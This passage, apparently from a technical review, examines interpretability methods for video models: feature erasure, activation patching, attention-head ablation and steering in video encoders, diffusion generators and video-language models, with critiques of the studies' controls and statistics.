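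They compared this with erasing the same number of static, intermediate, or random features. The static features in the table had t-statistics below 2 for all five properties, while the threshold for flagging a feature was above 4. The intermediate ones were active on the ball clips but were neither static nor flagged. The random ones were drawn from all the unflagged features, and their results are averages over three draws.

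| Accuracy (%) | Features erased | Nothing erased | Temporal | Intermediate | Static | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 109 | 62.9 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 62 | 68.1 | 57.8 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| TimeSformer | 16 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 45.5 | 49.0 |

VideoMAE's accuracy fell most when temporal features were erased, by 5.7 points, compared with 2.7 for static features. But V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell by 14.1 points when static features were erased and by 10.3 when temporal features were, the smallest drop of the four erasures. TimeSformer's accuracy fell most when intermediate features were erased. The half-point difference between its drops for temporal and static features is negligible, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

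Other experiments gave similarly mixed results. Tripling the activations of temporal features changed accuracy by at most half a point. Li and colleagues also had the models choose between two actions in 35 pairs that differ in one aspect of motion, such as pushing something left or right. Erasing temporal features lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for VideoMAE, compared with 0.9 for erasing random features. The drops were 1.7 and 2.2 points for V-JEPA 2, and 1.1 and 0.1 for TimeSformer.

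They also set single features to a large constant value on every token and counted how often this switched at least half of a pair's clips to the opposite action. For VideoMAE, this happened six times with temporal features and never with static ones. For the other two models combined, it happened eight times with temporal features and eight times with static ones.

There are several possible explanations for these results:

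- **Missed features.** The test can overlook a temporal feature whose signal is weak or not linearly related to any of the five properties. It is especially likely to miss direction, because the angle used to measure it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees between two nearly identical leftward movements. Some of the "static" features may therefore be temporal.
- **A narrow stimulus.** A feature for a hand moving left may never be active on a ball. Only 637 of the 6,144 SAE features for fine-tuned VideoMAE were testable on the ball clips, but 6,067 were active on Something-Something v2.
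- **SAE faults.** The SAEs reproduce the activations imperfectly and may combine temporal and static information in one feature. Erasing directions that carry more of the variance also does more damage, whatever they encode, so it would help to match the comparison sets on variance as well as number.
- **A classifier that assembles motion.** As in the coupling problem, a classifier can infer movement from static features that become active one after another. The DINOv2 results of Carreira and colleagues show that this can work well enough for respectable accuracy.

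Li and colleagues favor the last explanation but do not rule out the others. That explanation would also fit the difference between VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2. VideoMAE's standard classifier averages all the tokens before a linear readout, so it cannot compare time steps itself, whereas V-JEPA 2's attentive probe can because it receives the individual tokens. Retraining each classifier after the erasure would test this directly. If accuracy on left and right pushes recovered without the temporal features, the classifier could work out the direction from the remaining features.

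### Which property a feature encodes

The test cannot show which temporal property a feature encodes, because a feature flagged for acceleration may encode something else that changes along with it. In a second set of clips, Li and colleagues made speed and acceleration rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.88. For fine-tuned VideoMAE, 45 of the 59 SAE features flagged for acceleration were also flagged for speed. Someone who saw only those results might think the model encodes the two properties jointly.

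Making the properties uncorrelated avoids this mistake only for properties on the researcher's list. Li and colleagues prove that no set of clips can separate velocity from every other property that is separable from it in principle. With eight time steps, at least one such property always has a covariance with velocity that is at least 6/7 of velocity's variance.

Even a perfect set of clips would not settle the question, because the same activations can be described in more than one way. Suppose a model encodes velocity v along direction d₁ and acceleration a along d₂. For any number α,

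v d₁ + a d₂ = v (d₁ + α d₂) + (a − αv) d₂

Both sides of the equation describe identical activations, but velocity lies along a different direction on the right side. The velocity direction depends on whether we call the second property a or a − αv, and we can't determine which to use from the activations. Li and colleagues also show that the direction that covaries most with velocity can be perpendicular to the one that encodes it.

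The test also requires control over where objects start, so it does not work on ordinary footage. Researchers can extend it to other properties and to scenes with several objects, but each object needs an independent random start. If two balls share a random start, the distance between them can change in the same way in every clip. A static feature for "the balls are close together" would then vary with their motion, and the test could misclassify it as temporal.

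## Testing components by changing them

Probes and SAEs show what information an encoder contains. To find out what depends on that information, researchers have to change something inside the encoder and measure the effect. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or an average. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from another clip. Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation, or sets the activation to a chosen value along certain directions.

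The effect of changing a component is harder to define in video encoders, because they output vectors instead of answers. A researcher can measure what V-JEPA 2's predictor fills in, which class an attached classifier outputs, or what can be decoded from the changed activations with a probe. Only the first two measurements show whether the change affected what the system does.

### Choosing which time steps to change

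Suppose a model processes a video of a ball moving right in eight time steps, and a researcher replaces the activation at step 5 with one from a video of a ball moving left. The other seven steps still contain rightward motion, and attention can copy that information back into step 5 in the next layer, so the replaced activation may have mattered even if the output stays the same. Patching every step prevents this compensation but doesn't show which step mattered. One compromise is to patch a growing window, first step 8, then steps 7 and 8, and so on, and note when the output switches.

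The best tokens to patch also depend on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes patching in an image transformer that counts objects. Copying the token of an additional object into a one-object image changed the count from one to two, but only in early layers. In middle layers, the activation of an object present in both images already carried the count, so copying it from the one-object image into the two-object image changed the answer from two to one. The layer probably matters in video encoders too, since Joseph and colleagues found that information about a ball's direction spreads across the frame around layer 8. Patching the ball's own tokens may be enough only before that point.

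Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over all clips and tokens. This removes the clip's content, but also any information about position and time step, so accuracy may fall only because the model has lost the step number. Averaging over clips separately for each position and time step removes only the clip's content.

Researchers can also narrow what they measure. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) replaces each head's output in a video generator with its average over all positions, then measures the effect only in regions containing objects. It does this in the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, when most motion planning happens.

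### Aligning two clips

If a hand touches a cup at step 3 in one clip and step 5 in another, a researcher copying tokens from the first clip into the second can match them by time step or by event. Matching by event pairs the two touches, but in VideoMAE the copied token also carries position information from step 3. V-JEPA 2 applies position information again in each attention layer, so the copied token takes on the position of step 5, though it may still contain information about step 3 from earlier layers.

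Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, used the same property to repair shuffled clips in video-language models. He matched activations by source frame rather than sequence position and left the position settings unchanged.

Rendered clips allow a cleaner comparison. A researcher can make two clips in which a ball passes through the same place at the same time step, over the same background, but moves left in one and right in the other. Copying the token at the crossing point from one clip into the other then changes the ball's direction but not its current position. As a control, the researcher can copy the token from a third clip with slightly different lighting, in which the ball moves in the same direction as in the clip being changed. This should have no effect, and if it does have one, the model is reacting to the copying itself.

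The measure should also distinguish a patch that switches the model's answer from one that only disrupts the model. A patch from the left-moving ball should raise the score for "left", not just lower the score for "right". Rahman applied this principle to reversed videos by checking every answer against both the original event and the reversed one.

### Avoiding activations that never occur

Patching copies activations from real clips, but copying only part of an activation can produce one that no real clip would. Suppose a layer stores direction as a point on a circle, with (1, 0) for right and (0, 1) for up. Copying only the first number from a rightward clip into an upward one gives (1, 1), which is √2 times as far from the center as any real direction.

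Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that exhaustive patching of single coordinates produces points outside the shape formed by natural activations, unless that shape is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also tested three common methods on language models, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

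The unnatural part v does not matter if the later layers ignore it, so that f(h + v) = f(h). But an edit can also activate a pathway that real inputs never use. The output may then change as predicted, though for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

It helps to compare edited activations with those from many real clips at the same time step, and to repeat the comparison a few layers later. Steering should also stay within the natural range. If real clips have values between −2 and 2 along a direction, adding 10 produces a state that the model never reaches on real clips. Adding a leftward-motion vector to every token is also unrealistic in a clip where only a ball moves, because it implies that the floor is moving too.

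### Suppressing local attention

Joseph and colleagues measured how far each head in V-JEPA 2 attends. In the Physics Emergence Zone, about a third of the way through the encoder, they found unusually local heads alongside long-range ones. To test whether local attention matters there, they set the attention weights between nearby tokens to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. They defined "nearby" by distance in patches, time steps, or both.

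| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | IntPhys (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Up to 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Up to 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Up to 6 time steps | 0.80 | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Combined, 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| Combined, 7 patches and 3 time steps | below 0 | 56.4 | 29.7 |
| Combined, 13 patches and 6 time steps | below 0 | 50.8 | 11.2 |

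The two most striking drops come from different settings. In one, the direction score falls to 0.14 while IntPhys accuracy is still 61.7 percent. In the other, IntPhys accuracy falls to about chance while direction is still readable at 0.83. Direction and IntPhys performance both seem to depend on local attention, but probably on partly different connections.

ImageNet accuracy barely changes at mild settings, which suggests that the damage is specific to motion. But it falls by a tenth of its value when attention within three time steps is missing, and by two thirds at the strongest setting. ImageNet is also a lenient control because a still image presumably enters the encoder as a clip of identical frames, so a token cut off from its own time step can get the same content from another.

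The labels are also slightly misleading. Removing attention "up to 3 time steps" includes all attention within a token's own time step, and it removes 69 percent of all token pairs. Extending this to six time steps removes 97 percent of pairs and leaves tokens in six of the eight steps with nothing to attend to, yet direction is still readable at 0.80. The first combined setting does far more damage, although it removes at most 42 percent of pairs.

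Rescaling may be part of the reason. If a head gives 98 percent of its weight to nearby tokens, removing those tokens and rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by 50. The head then adds a full-strength mixture of distant tokens that it normally almost ignores, which could be worse than adding nothing. Joseph and colleagues don't report removing the same number of distant pairs or applying the same masks in other layers, controls that would show whether the effect depends on locality and depth.

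### Steering direction and plausibility

Joseph and colleagues also tried to change the direction represented in V-JEPA 2 Large. They trained a series of direction probes, as they had to count dimensions, and combined the probes' weights into a set of perpendicular axes V. They split each activation x into a part along these axes and a remainder:

x = Vc + x⊥

They then used least squares to find new coordinates c\* for which all the probes would read the target angle, and put the remainder back:

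x\* = Vc\* + x⊥

Steering with a single probe left an average error above 80 degrees, about the same as without steering. Steering with all the probes at layer 8 reduced it to less than 0.5 degrees. That result is probably too favorable, because the least-squares step forces those same probes toward the target. A stricter test measured the error with a separate probe trained on other clips. For a target of 90 degrees, the average error was 82.9 degrees before steering, above 50 with one to five steering probes, and 11.9 with 20.

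In this stricter test, both the edit and the reading took place at layer 8. No later layer processed the edited activations, so the experiment shows how the probes relate to each other, not how V-JEPA 2 uses direction. Changing only the two dimensions along its own weights can always move a two-output linear probe to any reading. Steering took dozens of dimensions here because the new probe used the many redundant signals differently from the steering probes. A later layer might use all of these dimensions or only two.

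Alam seems to report the opposite, that a single vector is enough to steer physical plausibility in VideoMAE-B. The method uses a concept activation vector, which is the weight vector w of a linear probe scaled to length one:

v = w / ‖w‖

Alam added αv to every token at layer 5 and tested the effect on 72 IntPhys clips. The probe's average probability of "impossible" rose from 0.595 to 1.0 at α = 5 and fell to about 0 at α = −5. The probe had already classified about three quarters of the clips as impossible before steering, so positive steering flipped 25 percent of its classifications and negative steering flipped 75 percent.

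This result follows from how the probe computes its score, w · h + b, where h is the average token. Adding αv to every token changes that score by α‖w‖, whatever the clip shows. A large enough α therefore makes any linear probe, even one trained on random labels, give the same answer for every clip.

Alam's test of different layers has a similar problem. The probe always read layer 5, so edits at layers 6 to 11 could not affect what it read. Those edits flipped no answers, while edits at layers 0 to 5 flipped 25 percent, and Alam takes this difference as evidence that the physics representation is localized. Alam also measured the angle between a random vector and the physics vector, but did not steer with the random vector.

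Alam's experiment does not contradict the need for many dimensions. Alam steers a yes-or-no judgment instead of an angle, and measures the result with the same probe that supplied the steering vector. By that measure, Joseph and colleagues' single-probe edit should also look successful. Alam estimates that plausibility takes two or three dimensions, compared with about 20 in V-JEPA 2. But Alam's probes started at only 70 percent accuracy, which is itself a doubtful figure, so a few rounds of removal could bring them close to chance.

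Video generators permit a more direct test because their output is a video. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) added a probe direction for rightward rolling while a generator was making a video of a ball that would have rolled left. This could reverse the ball's motion. They used a separate vector for each token instead of one pooled vector, and used the leftward direction as a control.

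### A strike and a gutter ball

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) examines whether a video transformer represents the outcome of an action even when its task does not require it. The study uses ViViT, which was trained to classify Kinetics-400 actions, and two bowling clips, one where the ball hits the pins and one where it goes into the gutter. ViViT labels both "bowling", with nearly equal scores of 17.0 and 16.5.

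A linear probe told the two clips apart perfectly from layer 0 on, which Chereddy rightly dismissed as a "fingerprint scanner" detecting superficial differences. He then measured the length of the difference between the clips' activations. It rose from about 75 at layer 5 to more than 250 at the end, and he took this as an emerging signal for the outcome. But every layer adds to the residual stream, so activations tend to get longer with depth, and the distance between any two clips' activations tends to grow too. Comparing two different strikes, which have the same outcome, would provide a baseline.

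For the patching experiment, Chereddy copied the output of one attention or MLP block (the small network that processes each token) from the strike run into the gutter run. He measured how much of the final difference this recovered:

recovery = ‖Δ_patch‖ / ‖Δ‖, with the sign of Δ_patch · Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the strike and gutter activations at layer 11, and Δ_patch is the change that the patch causes there.

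| Recovery (%) by layer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 54.4 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 40.4 | 37.7 | 44.4 | 47.6 |
| MLP | 60.2 | 57.5 | 49.1 | 42.6 | 42.1 | 58.7 | 43.4 |

Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence and MLPs turn it into a concept of success. Support for this division is weak because the gap averages only five percentage points, reverses at layer 10, and comes from one pair of clips.

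The formula also mostly ignores whether a patch moves the activation toward the strike. Suppose Δ is (10, 0) and a patch causes a change of (0.1, 5). The formula gives a recovery of 50 percent, although the patch covers only 1 percent of the distance in the right direction. Projecting Δ_patch onto Δ would fix this. The 14 percentages add up to 672 percent, so they are not shares of one signal.

In a separate test, Chereddy zeroed the 10 percent of tokens that contributed most to "bowling". The scores fell by only 0.34 and 0.02. He takes this as evidence that the outcome circuit works independently of the classification. A simpler explanation is that the remaining tokens still show a bowling alley, in which case we would learn nothing about the outcome from this test.

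Chereddy acknowledges that the circuit may depend on details of this pair of videos, such as background texture. A stronger study would use many strikes and gutter balls filmed from the same position, aligned at the moment the ball reaches the pins. Patching one strike into another would show how much recovery comes from differences unrelated to the outcome.

### Heads that matter together

Changing one component at a time can miss components that work together or replace each other. Yang and colleagues instead changed many attention heads at once in the large versions of V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE-v2, which have 384 heads each. They replaced the outputs of a random quarter of the heads with their means, trained a new linear probe on the result, and repeated this 3,000 times for each task. They measured a head's importance as the average loss of accuracy over the trials in which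 they replaced it. The method is much like that of Kowal and colleagues, who masked random sets of concepts.

In V-JEPA, removing the quarter of attention heads ranked most important lowered accuracy on ten Something-Something v2 actions by 34.3 percentage points. Removing the quarter with the shortest spatial attention range lowered it by 43.6 points. The test had 280 clips, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to three points. In the other three models, removing spatially local heads also lowered accuracy at least as much as removing the top-ranked heads.

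Removing heads in random sets explains part of the gap. If five heads can replace one another, accuracy falls only when all five are removed. When each trial removes a random quarter of the heads, this happens in about three of 3,000 trials, so the five heads' scores barely reflect their joint importance. Removing all the local heads at once removes such groups completely.

Local heads can also relay information over long distances. Yang and colleagues kept only the more local half of V-JEPA's heads, slightly changed the central token and measured how other tokens responded. Compared with when they kept only the long-range half, tokens at the edge of the frame responded less in early layers but more in later ones, because by then many short steps had carried the change outward. A head's range is therefore a poor guide to what it contributes to the network.

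A head's importance also depends on the MLP after it. When Yang and colleagues switched off the MLP in a block, the ranking of that block's heads changed substantially. So rankings measured in the intact model may not hold once other components are switched off.

They then replaced the heads' attention with patterns that depended only on the distance between tokens, not on the clip. This recovered 56 percent of the loss for the spatially local heads, 75 percent for the temporally local heads and 27 percent for the heads ranked most important. Much of what local heads do therefore seems to be routine mixing of neighboring tokens.

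Yang and colleagues found that removing local heads also lowered accuracy in recognizing musical instruments, a task that a model can largely solve from single frames. Local attention as such is therefore not specific to motion, which complicates the interpretation of Joseph and colleagues' attention experiment. The two experiments do not conflict, because Yang and colleagues removed heads throughout the network instead of only in the Physics Emergence Zone.

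Removing the quarter of heads ranked least important improved V-JEPA 2 by 12.9 points on the actions used for the ranking, but by at most 3.2 points on the other tasks. Yang and colleagues apparently ranked the heads on the same clips they used for testing, so part of the larger gain may come from fitting the ranking to those clips.

### What a convincing causal claim requires

A causal claim should predict a change in the model's behavior. Suppose V-JEPA 2 uses the direction of motion represented at layer 8 to predict where a ball will go. A researcher could change that direction, run the remaining layers and the predictor, and compare the prediction with the encoder's vectors for a ball at the new location. Xie and Alanwar made a similar comparison for hidden balls. If the claim is correct, turning the direction by 45 degrees should move the predicted ball by the matching amount without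 changing its color or speed.

If a classifier is attached to the model, the researcher also has to decide whether to retrain it after the edit. Keeping the classifier fixed shows what the existing system uses, while retraining it shows what information is still available.

Researchers should then compare the edit with the same edit along random directions that have the same number of dimensions and carry a similar share of the variance. Repeating the original edit at other layers shows whether the effect is specific to the chosen layer. The results must hold across many clips, including clips with objects and backgrounds not used to find the direction.

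Removing information and inserting it test different things. If inserting leftward motion makes the predictor place the ball further left, the edited activations are enough to change the prediction. If removing direction has no effect, the model may not use direction, or it may have used another copy of it instead. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that removing larger groups of components can help distinguish these cases.

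Among the encoder studies, the feature-erasure experiments by Li and colleagues come closest to this standard. They erased several sets of features of equal size and compared how the classifier's answers changed. But the results differed between models, so even these experiments have not yet shown that video encoders generally rely on their temporal features.

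## Locating motion in video generators

An encoder processes a clip once, but a video generator runs its whole network dozens of times to make one clip. Researchers looking for motion in a generator therefore have to choose which stage of this process to examine, as well as which layer and which tokens.

Most current generators are diffusion transformers, which make a clip by gradually removing noise. A separate network, the variational autoencoder or VAE, first compresses video into a smaller grid of vectors called the latent. The VAE of the generator Wan 2.1, for example, turns 97 frames of 256 by 256 pixels into 25 time steps of 32 by 32 positions, so every step after the first covers four frames. Training mixes a clean latent x₁ with random noise x₀:

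x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The transformer receives this mixture, the value of t and a text prompt, and learns to predict the velocity v = x₁ − x₀. To generate a clip, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 0 and repeatedly moves the latent a short way along the predicted velocity, often in 50 steps. The VAE then decodes the result into pixels. Each predicted v also gives an estimate of the finished clip, x_t + (1 − t)v, called the clean estimate.

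Fifty denoising steps produce 50 times as many activations as a single forward pass, or 100 times as many with classifier-free guidance, which runs the transformer both with and without the prompt. The same head can also do different things at different steps. It may help determine where a ball goes while the latent is mostly noise, then only refine the ball's appearance once its path is fixed. Averaging over all steps would mix these two roles.

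Papers on diffusion sometimes use "temporal" for changes between denoising steps, as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* does.

### Finding heads that follow motion

Some generators, such as Open-Sora, have separate heads for attention between frames, as TimeSformer does. CogVideoX and Wan use joint attention, so researchers have to work out which heads are temporal. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) identifies the temporal heads in CogVideoX to copy the motion of one video into another.

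They first compared each head's attention map with two templates. The temporal template links each position to the same position in other frames, and the spatial template links patches within a frame. They then computed a displacement map for each head. For patch i in one frame, they found the patch j in another frame that received the most attention:

displacement(i) = position(j) − position(i)

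If a patch in column 10 attends most to column 13, the map shows movement three patches to the right. Temporal heads matched optical flow better than spatial heads, both in direction and in overall correlation.

This comparison favors temporal heads. The maps rescale attention to sum to one within each pair of frames, so a spatial head's map comes from weights that have little effect when the model runs. The temporal template is also an imperfect measure of motion, because a head that matched it exactly would show no displacement.

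A more basic problem is that the researcher subtracts the two positions to get the displacement, and the head may only be matching similar patches. A head that links red patches to red patches will follow a red ball, and its displacement map will show the ball's motion even if no feature represents that motion. This is another form of the coupling problem. Jung and colleagues found that the maps sometimes linked patches that looked similar but belonged to different things, and corrected these links using the similarity of the model's features.

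To find heads that preserve the layout of a scene, they used attention entropy, H = −Σ Aₖ log Aₖ, where Aₖ is the attention given to token k. Entropy is low when a head concentrates on few tokens, so they selected heads with entropy below the median of 7. If the logarithm is natural, 7 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 1,100 tokens, so these heads are concentrated only relative to the others. Copying features from the reference video into these heads preserved its layout, while copying into all heads also brought in noise and the original subject's appearance. Selecting heads this way is therefore useful for controlling a generator, but it doesn't show that layout or motion is confined to those heads.

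### When a trajectory appears

*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* traces how an object's path forms in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. The main example is a basketball that falls onto a wooden floor and bounces. In cross-attention, video tokens attend to the words of the prompt, so their attention to "basketball" indicates where the model is placing the ball.

At the first of 50 denoising steps, this attention looks like noise. By step 3 each frame has several candidate regions, by step 5 they have mostly converged, and by step 7 the path is clear. The researchers measured this by calculating how much of each head's attention fell inside the ball's final region. Entropy alone would have misled them, because one head in layer 15 had low entropy but none of its attention fell in that region.

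They then gave each head two scores. Convergence speed is the share of the head's attention inside the ball's final region, averaged over the first 10 steps. Contribution estimates how much the head changes the prompt's effect on the predicted velocity in that region. They then set groups of heads to zero and watched the resulting videos.

| Convergence speed | Contribution | Effect of setting the heads to zero |
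|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Below 0.5 | Ball stops moving, but path is unchanged if most heads in the first two layers are spared |
| Below 0.1 | Above 0.5 | Path unchanged |
| Above 0.1 | Above 1.0 | Path collapses |
| Above 0.1 | Very low | Starting position shifts slightly, path otherwise unchanged |

The heads in the last row trace the ball's path in their attention maps, but the ball's motion hardly depends on them. They probably respond to information that other heads have already written into the tokens along that path. Selecting motion heads by their attention maps alone would wrongly include them.

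The first row complicates the classification, because the researchers excluded the early heads only after finding that removing the whole group stopped the ball. They also judged the videos by eye. They report that the four types appear in most of the other prompts and random seeds they tried.

Self-attention then determines which candidate region prevails in each frame. In one failed clip, the leading candidate for the ball in frame 14 of the latent was a low position at step 2. By step 3, frame 10 had settled on a higher position, and a similarly high region in frame 14 overtook the low one. In the finished clip, the ball bounced in midair and stopped.

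The researchers attribute the problem to Wan's rotary position encoding, which is similar to V-JEPA 2's and makes tokens attend more to nearby positions. Across frames, tokens therefore favor roughly the same place, so an implausible position that settles early can pull neighboring frames toward it. Jung and colleagues use the same attention pattern to recognize temporal heads.

Slowing the spatial rotations during the first five steps raised the physical-commonsense score on VideoPhy, a benchmark of 343 prompts, from 29.5 to 39.9 percent without training. With fine-tuning, the same change raised the score from 35.6 to 42.0 percent. Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the second gain is less certain. This second gain came entirely from scenes involving solids, as the researchers would expect if the problem lies in large movements. Without fine-tuning, scenes containing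 only fluids improved by seven points, so the change may also help in other ways.

### How heads specialize during training

Most studies examine a generator after training. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (Ha, Anik and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks every temporal-attention head during nine Open-Sora training runs, three at each of three model sizes from 306 million to 1.03 billion parameters. All the runs used 16-frame clips from UCF-101.

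For each head, they measured how concentrated its attention was across the 16 frames:

concentration = 1 − average entropy / log 16

Attention spread evenly over all frames scores 0, attention to a single frame scores 1, and attention split evenly among four frames scores 0.5. They selected heads whose concentration rose by more than 0.1 and whose curve passed a statistical test for a change in trend. In one run of the 760-million-parameter model, the averages were:

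| Temporal heads | Number | Training step 1,000 | Training step 95,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 16 | 0.258 | 0.488 |
| All others | 432 | 0.252 | 0.096 |
| All | 448 | 0.252 | 0.110 |

Average concentration across all heads falls by more than half, while concentration in the 16 selected heads nearly doubles. If those 16 heads hadn't changed, the final overall average would have been about 0.102 instead of 0.110. A difference this small is easy to miss, particularly when concentration falls in the other 432 heads. The overall average was flat or falling in all nine runs.

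Ha and colleagues chose heads that rose, so the selected heads had to show a rise. The number selected also depends on the threshold. In the four main runs, the statistical test alone kept 226 to 496 heads, while adding the 0.1 threshold left 16 to 75. Two runs of the largest model that differed only in random seed had 75 and 26 selected heads.

The location of these heads is more repeatable, since every run had some in the first temporal block. In each of two runs of the 760-million-parameter model, 8 of that block's 16 heads were selected. The runs had five of these heads in common, compared with the four expected by chance. The block therefore specializes reliably, but which of its heads specialize varies between runs. Outside the first block, Ha and colleagues found no reliable agreement between runs.

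Attention can also be concentrated without involving motion. Of the 34 selected heads whose attention maps were examined, 20 attended mainly within the same frame, 13 attended mainly to neighboring frames, and one had diffuse attention. A head that attends mainly within a frame passes little information between frames, even though it is called a temporal head.

Ha and colleagues drew the noise level at random at each checkpoint, which could have confounded these measurements. When they repeated the measurements at five fixed noise levels, the ranking of heads by their rise in concentration was similar, with a median correlation between 0.71 and 0.93 in each run. This suggests that the training trend holds across denoising steps.

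Removing ten selected heads did not significantly change warp error, a measure of mismatch between frames after correcting for motion. But warp error had a correlation of about 0.91 with the amount of motion, so it is a poor test of whether these heads keep a video coherent.

### Whether generators know more than they show

To probe a generator on a clip it did not make, researchers have to put the clip into a state the transformer would encounter while denoising. Esmati and colleagues ran the sampler backward, from the clip's clean latent to noise, and recorded activations along the way. They did this for Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video on IntPhys and InfLevel.

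Linear probes on the smallest Wan model, halfway through denoising, distinguished possible from impossible clips with an average accuracy of 81.3 percent across all layers, compared with 71.4 percent for V-JEPA 2 Large. Averaging over every layer lowers the score of an encoder whose early layers are near chance. Wan's best layer reached 88.9 percent, within the range that Joseph and colleagues found in V-JEPA 2's middle layers on IntPhys.

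The reverse process needs many steps. Wan's probe accuracy was 82 percent with 100 steps but 57 percent with 20, even though the noise recovered in 20 steps still reproduced the clip well. A good reconstruction therefore does not by itself show that the intermediate activations are suitable for probing.

These results show that a generator's activations distinguish possible clips from impossible ones. The probes were tested only on benchmark clips, so the results don't show whether the generator represents the correct physics while producing an impossible clip itself.

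Esmati and colleagues also argue that the transformer constructs the physical signal, because linear probes on the VAE's latent performed at chance. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) found the signal in Wan's latent with a simple transformation, which divides the frame into a 4 by 4 grid and takes the absolute change in each cell from one time step to the next. A linear readout of these changes ranked the possible clip above the impossible one in 77.9 percent of IntPhys pairs. The transformer may make plausibility much easier to read, but its input already contained the information.

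A fair test of whether a model's activations contain information missing from its clean estimate compares the two at the same denoising step, using equally flexible readouts. Ghorbani ran this test on models that generate moving human skeletons, whose balance and falling speed can be calculated from the joints. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on one model's activations predicted the finished motion's balance with an R² of 0.850, compared with 0.784 for the balance calculated directly from the clean estimate. But a tuned nonlinear readout of the estimate reached 0.889, and adding the activations did not improve it.

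The rate at which a jumping figure falls was an exception. Adding the activations raised R² from 0.351 to 0.428 at the same stage, so the layers contained information that Ghorbani could not read from the estimate. The gain had almost disappeared by 60 percent of denoising. It is still unknown whether video generators behave the same way. Ghorbani suggests testing them with a quantity that can be measured in the finished video, such as the falling speed of a tracked object.

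### Sparse autoencoders for generators

In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo to remove nudity and celebrities' faces from generated clips. They report finding no earlier work on SAEs in text-to-video diffusion models.

Their SAE processes each time step separately, using convolutions that combine neighboring positions within it. Part of the dictionary describes the general scene, and the rest is divided into separate sections for the concepts to remove. During training, the SAE receives masks from the generator's cross-attention that locate each concept. This makes it closer to a supervised detector than to the SAEs trained on encoders. The concepts it targets involve appearance, not motion.

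Wang and colleagues use SAE features to find the region where a concept appears, then steer that region toward a safe prompt. They recompute the region at every denoising step because the concept's location shifts. On HunyuanVideo, this method reduced the rate of detected nudity from 68.1 to 7.1 percent, while only subtracting the concept's SAE features reduced it to 51.3 percent. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from the steering, so the result is better evidence that the features locate nudity than that they control it.

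A loss that keeps scene features steady between time steps helps preserve the background. It raised similarity to the original video from 47.4 to 65.7 on a 100-point scale.

### What carries over from encoders

In video generators too, the layers where a property is easiest to read can differ from those that most influence the output. Plausibility was easiest to read at block 22 of Wan's 30, but adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 reduced the plausibility of generated clips most. However, Esmati and colleagues measured this reduction with their own probes, and noise in early blocks may simply degrade the whole video. The best depth for probing also doesn't transfer directly between V-JEPA 2 and Wan, since V-JEPA 2's peak is in the middle third of its network.

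Suppressing local attention in V-JEPA 2 damaged the readout of direction, whereas weakening Wan's preference for nearby positions improved the physics in its videos. These results can't be compared directly, because the first change removes local connections and the second makes distant ones easier to use.

Tests of hidden objects would need a new design for Wan. With an encoder, a researcher can end the clip before the object reappears. Wan generates all the frames together, although some middle frames settled before others in the failed basketball clip. A token from the hidden period can therefore attend to the object's later position while both are still taking shape.

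The No-False-Positives test could work on generators if researchers added independent noise to balanced clips, because such noise would not favor any direction of motion. Running the sampler backward is less suitable because the transformer mixes frames at every backward step, so the latent for one time step may already contain information about the others before the next pass begins. A feature that depends only on that time step's latent could then be mistaken for a temporal one. The VAE causes the same problem to a lesser degree by combining four frames into one time step.

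## Tracing temporal order through video-language models

A video-language model generates text answers to questions about a clip. A vision encoder turns the frames into vectors, a projector converts those vectors into tokens that a language model can accept, and the language model processes the video tokens, then the question, and generates an answer. Suppose the answer is that someone opened a door and then took a towel, when the person actually took the towel first. Fixing this error requires knowing which of the three parts lost the order.

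A video-language model may get temporal order wrong because the encoder never compared the frames, because the projector blended the time steps together, or because the order reached the language model but went unused. V-JEPA-LM had this last problem with speed. A probe could read speed from the encoder, but the attached language model guessed.

### Forward or backward?

*Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) follows one kind of temporal information all the way through video-language models. The task is to say whether a clip of an irreversible event is playing forward or backward. Each test clip appears in both directions, so chance accuracy is 50 percent, while people score 89.2 percent.

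They first trained an attentive probe on frozen encoders to detect reversed clips, using Something-Something v2 with half the clips reversed. Two sizes of V-JEPA scored 85.0 and 88.8 percent, and InternVideo2 scored 81.1 percent before any training on text. Encoders that work mainly on individual frames scored around chance, with 50.0 percent for DINOv2, 49.5 for Qwen2-VL's encoder and 50.7 for Qwen2.5-VL's.

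DINOv2 could not have scored differently, because it produces the same set of tokens for a clip and its reverse, and this probe ignores token order. *RESUME* (2026) shows this with frozen frame features. Reversing a clip never changed the output of a probe that treated all frames alike, but it changed the outputs of two simple order-sensitive probes for 80 and 86 percent of clips.

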